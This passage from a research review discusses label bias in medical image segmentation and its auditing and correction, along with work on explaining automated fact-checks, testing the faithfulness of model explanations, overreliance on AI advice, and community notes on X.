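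Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), from Calgary and Imperial College London, provide independent evidence that biased labels cause separate problems in training and in measurement. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, they trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms and grouped the images by scanner manufacturer. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients with moderately dense tissue as not dense. They then set the model's threshold on a separate validation set so that it would wrongly flag 10% of the images without dense tissue. The table gives the true-positive rate for the group with the biased labels.

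| Group | No biased labels | Biased training labels | Biased training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic (89% of images) | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| GE (8%) | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Fujifilm (3%) | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |

For the largest group, nearly all the harm came from the validation labels. Mislabelled images that the model correctly flagged counted as false alarms, so keeping false alarms at 10% required a threshold so strict that the model missed almost half of the dense cases. The small groups had little influence on the threshold, so most of the harm to them came from training. The networks could tell the manufacturers apart perfectly, and Stanley and colleagues suggest that the networks learned a separate, wrong rule for the affected scanner. The errors were artificial and affected groups of scanners, so the effects may differ in size for groups of patients.

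### An audit without clean labels

Auditors rarely have clean labels to compare with. Parikh and colleagues therefore adapt confident learning, an existing technique for finding mislabelled examples, to segmentation:

1. They divide the images into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four. This is called cross-fitting, and it means that no model judges labels it has learned from.
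2. They set a confidence threshold for each class $a$, where 1 is the structure and 0 the background. The threshold $\hat\tau_a$ is the average probability that the models give to class $a$ in the pixels labelled $a$.
3. They assign each pixel to the class whose probability reaches its threshold, or to the more probable class if both or neither do.
4. They collect the confident disagreements $E_i$, the pixels in image $i$ where the assigned class reaches its threshold but differs from the label.

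Write $Y_i$ for the labelled outline and $\hat Y_i$ for the set of pixels that the models assign to the structure. The label error rate for an image is

$$\text{LER}_i = \frac{|E_i|}{|Y_i \cup \hat Y_i|}.$$

A group's rate is the average over its images. The ratio between the suspect group $b$ and the reference group $c$ is

$$\text{RR} = \frac{\text{LER}_b}{\text{LER}_c},$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. A ratio above 1 means that the suspected errors are concentrated in the suspect group.

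The directional rate separates disagreements where the label includes a pixel and the model rejects it ($E_i^{+}$) from those where the label leaves out a pixel and the model includes it ($E_i^{-}$):

$$\text{DR}_i = \frac{|E_i^{+}| - |E_i^{-}|}{|Y_i \cup \hat Y_i|}.$$

In an invented example, a labelled outline contains 100 pixels. The model confidently rejects 20 of them and adds none. The error rate is 20/100 = 0.20 and the direction is +0.20, so the label is probably too large. If the model also confidently added 20 pixels outside the outline, the error rate would be 40/120 = 0.33 and the direction would be zero. If one group had an average error rate of 0.20 and the other 0.05, the ratio would be 4.

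The method worked best on the faces. The error rate for men stayed at about 3%, while the rate for women rose from 3.1% with no shrunken labels to 9.3% with a quarter shrunk and 15.0% with half shrunk. With half shrunk, the direction was −6.1%, which correctly indicated that the labels were too small. With all the labels shrunk, it weakened to −2.9% because the models had learned the same error.

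It did much worse on 651 microscope images of cells, which came with two sets of outlines, one about 4% larger than the other. The researchers tinted some of the images and gave the larger outlines to a growing share of the tinted group. The ratio was 1.34 before they biased any labels and 1.23 when all the tinted images had the larger outlines. An auditor would have raised a false alarm in the first case and seen a slightly weaker signal in the second.

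The results for photographs of skin lesions are hard to interpret. In the IMA++ dataset, the error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers added any bias. The labels for darker skin may be worse, or lesions may be harder to outline on darker skin. The audit also found an elevated error rate in ISIC, another skin dataset, but ISIC has no clean labels to check that result against.

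Changing the models' overall confidence made almost no difference to which pixels they flagged, because the thresholds moved too. Moving the thresholds does not help when a model is systematically wrong, as it was with the fully shrunken labels.

In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) propose a different test for classification, which estimates how much each training example affects a model's predictions. In a dataset of handwritten digits, they flipped 20% of the labels in one class, and the test detected nearly 90% of these errors. On chest X-rays, wrongly labelled images consistently had more influence than others.

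### Correcting for annotation style

Parikh and colleagues also propose a way to train on biased labels. It treats the bias as a difference in annotation style that the network can learn and then set aside:

1. The network turns an image into a list of features $f_k$. For each group $g$, it learns a scale $\gamma_{g,k}$ and a shift $\delta_{g,k}$, and changes the features to $f'_k = \gamma_{g,k} f_k + \delta_{g,k}$. The rest of the network, which draws the outline, is the same for everyone.
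2. In an optional step, training ignores a narrow band of pixels around the edge of each label in the suspect group, where errors are most likely. It still uses the interior.
3. For new images, the network always applies the reference group's scale and shift. It therefore draws every outline in the reference group's style and doesn't need to know which group a patient belongs to.

The researchers compared this with penalties for violating demographic parity or equalized odds, methods that make the groups' representations more alike, and methods designed for random label noise. The table gives the real gap in IoU between the groups, in percentage points. Half of the suspect group's labels were biased in the face and skin data (IMA++), and all of them in the cell data.

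| Method | Faces | Cells | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.5 | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| Fairness penalties (three versions) | 5.6–5.8 | 3.4–3.6 | 13.1–13.9 |
| Similar representations (three) | 5.5–6.7 | 3.7–3.9 | 13.0–13.9 |
| Methods for label noise (two) | 5.8–6.6 | 3.7–3.9 | 14.6–14.7 |
| Ignoring edges only | 7.9 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| Group styles | 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Group styles, ignoring edges | 0.5 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
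| Group styles, automatic reference | 4.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

Learning group styles almost closed the gap for faces and cut it by about two thirds for skin. It also raised average IoU from 93.1% to 96.8% for faces and from 81.7% to 85.8% for skin. The fairness penalties also narrowed the gap for skin, but they lowered average IoU to just under 80%. When all the women's outlines were shrunk, the gap for faces fell from 21.0 to 8.9 points. For cells, learning group styles was no better than a simple demographic parity penalty. Ignoring edges as well brought no consistent benefit, and ignoring edges alone made results worse in two of the three datasets.

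An auditor who had only the biased labels would have missed the improvement. When half the women's outlines were shrunk, the real gap fell from 5.5 to 0.5 points, but the apparent gap rose from 11.5 to 12.0 because the corrected outlines no longer matched the shrunken labels.

The correction depends on someone choosing the group with cleaner labels. The automatic version picks the group with the lower average loss in the first few rounds of training, and it chose correctly in every test where one group had cleaner labels. But a low loss may only mean that the cases are easier. Men's faces had a slightly lower loss than women's even when no labels were biased. In the breast MRI data, models did better on older patients even with expert labels, so the automatic version would probably choose older patients whichever group had the cleaner labels. The network might then outline younger patients'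 tumours in a style it had learned from older patients' smaller tumours.

There may also be no group with clean labels to choose. When the researchers put errors in 85% of one group's labels and 65% of the other's, the audit's ratio was about 1, and the correction recovered only about two points of the nine-point gap between the groups.

In a smaller experiment on the faces, two simpler remedies worked better than learning group styles. Learning group styles reduced the gap from 10.7 to 6.4 points, training only on the men's images reduced it to 1.3, and ordinary training followed by a short round on 200 images with clean labels reduced it to 0.5. Leaving out a whole group is riskier in medicine, where the model may need to learn that group's anatomy, but it may be realistic for a hospital to have experts relabel a few hundred scans.

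## Explaining automated fact-checks

Nobody can look up a language model's real reasons for a verdict, so there is no reference for judging its natural language explanations, whereas auditors of a segmentation model can ask experts for better reference labels.

Automated fact-checking systems imitate the work of professional fact-checkers, which Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, divide into four steps:

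1. Choose a claim worth checking.
2. Search for evidence.
3. Decide on a verdict.
4. Explain the verdict to the public.

Most research on explanation in this field covers only how the evidence supports the verdict. The professionals wanted more than that.

### What fact-checkers want explained

Warren and her colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in June and July 2024. Most had little interest in an explanation of how a tool picks out claims to check, since a bad suggestion does little harm. But when a tool searches for evidence, they wanted to know which sources it had checked and why it rated a document as relevant. They preferred primary sources, such as court documents and official statistics, whereas automated systems tend to rely on Wikipedia, news articles and existing fact-checks.

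They were most demanding about verdicts:

- **Process.** They wanted a tool to describe its work in terms of their own, for example which posts it searched and with which keywords. One journalist had used a tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she could not follow.
- **Evidence.** They wanted to see the exact passage, or the exact second of a video, behind a verdict, so that they could check it themselves.
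- **Uncertainty.** Several did not know how to read a confidence score. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another wanted the tool to give its reasons for doubt, for instance that a report's author had often had papers retracted.
- **Training data.** Seven wanted to know what data a tool had learned from. A Nigerian journalist had found that most tools could not understand his accent.

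Fact-checkers also want readers to be able to repeat their work. Some avoid paid tools for this reason.

Only three of the ten interviewees made comments that the researchers classified as being about faithfulness, though nine wanted tools to explain their processes, which is arguably the same wish. The sample was small and the interviews were all in English, but the last two produced no new themes. A bigger problem is that people can be wrong about what would help them. Warren and her colleagues cite an experiment in which free-text explanations helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists.

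### CLUE

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, respond to the request for reasons for doubt. Their method, CLUE, appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026. It takes a claim and two or more pieces of evidence, and works as follows:

1. **Measure the uncertainty.** The model gives a probability $P(y)$ to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities,
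$$u = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y).$$
It is zero when one verdict has all the probability, and reaches its maximum of about 1.10 when all three are equally likely.
2. **Find related passages.** Language models contain many "attention heads", components that determine how much the model draws on one word when it processes another. CLUE picks the head in the final layer that matters most for the verdict. A clustering algorithm then groups words that this head links strongly, which yields pairs of short passages, or spans, from the claim and the evidence.
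3. **Label each pair.** A second model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, decides whether the two spans agree, disagree or are unrelated.
4. **Write the explanation.** The first model receives the three most important pairs along with three worked examples. It states its verdict and then explains how the pairs affect its certainty.
5. **Steer the model (optional).** In the 100 heads that affect uncertainty most, CLUE multiplies the attention to words outside the chosen spans by 0.01 and rescales the rest. A head that gave the spans 20% of its attention would then give them 96%.

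One example comes from Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, who used CLUE to write explanations for an experiment. The claim is that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model rated this false, with 31% certainty. The lightly edited explanation gives three reasons:

- A headline in the first document denies that a professor said this, which makes the model more certain that the claim is false.
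- The words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" match the claim, which makes it less certain.
- The words "expended to" match "invested in building", which also makes it less certain.

The second reason is wrong about the evidence, because the matching words come from the same headline, which quotes the claim in order to deny it. If the explanation is faithful, it reveals a real flaw in the model, and a reader could conclude that 31% understates the strength of the evidence. But the explanation contains little about windmills. An ordinary explanation of the same verdict stated that a windmill on a good site could generate as much energy as was used to build it within three years, and cited a second document that CLUE's explanation left out.

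The 31% was presumably calculated from the entropy. It is also easy to misread as the probability that the model gave to "false". That probability must be at least a third, because "false" was the most likely of three verdicts.

Some of CLUE's errors come from the spans. In a manual check of 150 pairs, 35 contained an incomplete or unclear span, such as "D" for "vitamin D". GPT-4o labelled 86% of the pairs correctly, and 13 of its 21 errors reached the final explanations. The models also followed their instructions loosely. In the main tests, their explanations mentioned at most 44% of the pairs they had received, even with steering.

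CLUE meets only part of what the fact-checkers asked for. It can point to conflicts between documents, but it does not assess whether a source is reliable, which one fact-checker gave as an example of a reason for doubt. It also starts from evidence that someone has already found, so it cannot explain how that evidence was found.

### Testing faithfulness

A test of CLUE has to establish whether the spans it mentions affect the model's uncertainty. The approach goes back to *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), in which Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues proposed two tests.

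The first test inserts words into the input until the prediction changes, and then checks whether the new explanation mentions them. In one example, a model had to compare a description of a musician in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered that the description neither implied nor contradicted the sentence. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model answered "contradiction", but it explained that a man is not a tall person and did not mention "blue".

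The second test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. One model generated the explanation that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the first implied the second, which contradicts the explanation.

Atanasova and her colleagues ran the tests on four versions of T5-base, a small language model by current standards. The table shows the share of all test examples in which they found an unfaithful explanation.

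| Dataset | Task | Inserted words | Rebuilt input |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence imply another? | 31–37% | 8–10% |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 49–59% | Not tested |
| ComVE | Which sentence defies common sense? | 43–52% | 23–40% |

The low figures for rebuilt inputs in e-SNLI are misleading because the researchers could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs. Roughly a fifth of the rebuilt inputs failed.

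None of these figures is an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The first test counts an explanation as unfaithful if any attempted insertion shows it to be, so trying more words finds more failures. An inserted word may also change the prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input. Atanasova and her colleagues acknowledge both problems, though they expect the second to be rare.

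An explanation can pass the first test without showing why the model reached its verdict. The hypothetical fact-checking model described earlier rates every claim containing "cover-up" as false, so if a researcher adds that word to a true claim, the verdict flips. The explanation "there is no evidence of a cover-up" passes because it includes the word, but it doesn't show that the word alone decided the verdict. A model that copied its whole input into every explanation would also pass every time.

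CLUE's evaluation uses a later version of the test that avoids the copying problem. Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into 600 examples from each of two datasets, making 12 variants of each example. HealthVer pairs health claims with scientific evidence, and DRUID pairs claims from fact-checking websites with documents from the web. They calculated the correlation between how much a word changed the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned it. A positive value means that explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. The baseline prompts the model to find and discuss the relevant spans by itself.

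| Model | Dataset | Baseline | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B | HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo-2-13B | DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B | HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE improved on the baseline in every case, but the correlations are tiny. Even the highest, 0.102, means mentions account for only about 1% of the variation in how much the words mattered. Four of the six results with steering were statistically significant at the 1% level, but the calculation treated the 12 variants of each example as independent, which probably overstates the significance.

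The choice of model seems to matter more than CLUE. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before it answers, scored 0.12 on HealthVer with the baseline prompt and 0.18 with CLUE and steering. Its baseline score was higher than any score in the table.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a more basic objection to such tests. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, they argue that the tests measure only self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together. The tests compare predictions and explanations without examining how the model produced them, and two unrelated internal processes could produce a matching pair.

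Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They studied the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer, using six faithfulness metrics. They trained three models to score better on one metric at a time and checked whether the models also improved on the others, as they should if the metrics all measured the same thing. Gains often did not carry over among metrics that alter the input or the written reasoning. Gains were more consistent when the models were trained on a metric that makes the model unlearn the knowledge in its reasoning and then checks whether the answer changes.

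That does not make the unlearning metric correct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a PhD thesis supervised by Augenstein and Atanasova, cites evidence that unlearning irrelevant text can also change the metric's scores substantially. Sun concludes that researchers should use several metrics together, and that comparing metrics cannot show which comes closest to real faithfulness.

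Researchers still use the insertion test. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used it with 20 insertions per example to evaluate a method in which models revise their own explanations. This seems reasonable if researchers use the test to catch unfaithful explanations, because an explanation that omits a word that reversed the verdict has left out something important, whatever happened inside the model. The objection is much stronger against treating a good score as proof that an explanation is faithful.

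### Explanations and overreliance

A faithful explanation may still be useless to readers, and the evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations is weak. Sun and her colleagues asked 12 people to rank explanations of 40 claims. They report that CLUE's explanations came first 67–78% of the time, depending on the criterion, against 24–34% for the baseline. These figures appear to combine two versions of CLUE, which would together come first 67% of the time by chance, since there were three explanations to choose from. The average ranks for overall quality were almost the same (1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions, 1.97 for the baseline), and the raters mostly disagreed with one another.

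In an experiment presented at the FAccT conference in 2026, Warren and colleagues tested what people do with explanations. They recruited 208 English speakers online, without selecting for expertise in fact-checking, and divided them into three groups. One saw CLUE's explanations of the model's uncertainty, another saw ordinary explanations of the verdict, and the third saw only the verdict and the certainty score.

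Each participant judged eight claims. The model's verdict was wrong for four of them, and its certainty was high for four and low for the other four. Participants could click to read the two documents behind each verdict. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
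| Followed correct advice | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Followed wrong advice | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Used the evidence, by their own account | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Overall, participants followed wrong advice 36% of the time (the measure of overreliance here) and rejected correct advice 27% of the time. By this count, they made the appropriate choice in about 69% of cases. They followed the model more often when its certainty was high (63%) than when it was low (47%), whether or not it was right.

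The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance, and the results were in that direction. But they had planned the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a small one.

Participants who saw no explanation were much more likely to open every document. Even so, participants in all three groups said they used the evidence in about two thirds of their decisions, more than any other source. Explanations may have let some people find what they needed without reading everything. Some participants also used the documents to catch errors in the explanations.

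Warren and her colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped participants to judge the AI's output, whichever explanation they saw. But every group had this access, so the experiment cannot show whether it prevents overreliance. The results do suggest that the way evidence is presented affects whether people read it. Almost everyone opened at least one document, whereas only 10–28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to external sources. The researchers had put the documents next to the verdict, though the task itself may also have encouraged people to read them.

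Other features of the experiment limit how far the results apply:

- All the verdicts and explanations came from one model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B. Stronger models may make errors that are harder to spot.
- The researchers edited the explanations to make their length and structure consistent, and added information where the model had failed to follow instructions. Unedited explanations might be less helpful.
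- They hid the names of the sources and told participants to consider all the evidence reasonably reliable. Professional fact-checkers spend much of their time deciding exactly that.

Participants wanted the missing source names and tried to guess how reliable the documents were. Some trusted documents more if they contained statistics, which are a poor guide to reliability because misleading sources can quote them too.

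### Community notes and professional fact-checks

In the windmill example, the headline that the model misread appears to come from a professional fact-check. Social media users also draw on such fact-checks. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write "community notes" that explain why a post is misleading. X shows a note under the post only if users with different viewpoints rate it helpful.

In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) downloaded all 1.5 million notes written between January 2021 and January 2025. They removed notes that were not in English, were on posts users had judged not misleading, or were about advertising, spam or phishing. They classified the links in the remaining 664,000 notes by using lists of known websites and searching the addresses for terms like "fact-check", and used GPT-4 for the rest.

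At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. An earlier study found an overall share of 1.2%, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking departments as news. Links to fact-checks were more common in notes about health, science and scams, and about twice as common in notes on posts connected to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory, which is hard to refute in a few lines.

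Borenstein and colleagues conclude that volunteers cannot produce high-quality notes independently of professional fact-checkers. This goes further than the data, because 93% of the helpful notes did not link to a fact-check. The 5% is a lower bound, since volunteers may read a fact-check without citing it, but nobody knows how often that happens. The difference between 7% and 1% does not show that the links made notes more helpful, because volunteers may cite fact-checks more often for claims that are clearly false. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that volunteers depend on professionals for some of the most difficult and consequential claims.

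The question matters because platforms have been moving from professional fact-checkers to volunteers. In early 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its partnerships with fact-checkers in the United States and introduce community notes. Such partnerships help fund independent fact-checking organisations. According to Warren and colleagues, there were 439 fact-checking projects worldwide in May 2024, and the number was already falling.

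*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues for keeping both community moderation and professional fact-checking. Volunteers do unpaid research for profitable companies and may see violent or abusive material without the training and psychological support that professionals receive. If fact-checking organisations shrink, researchers could compare the notes volunteers write about health rumours and conspiracy theories before and after. This would test how much volunteers depend on these organisations more directly than counting links does.
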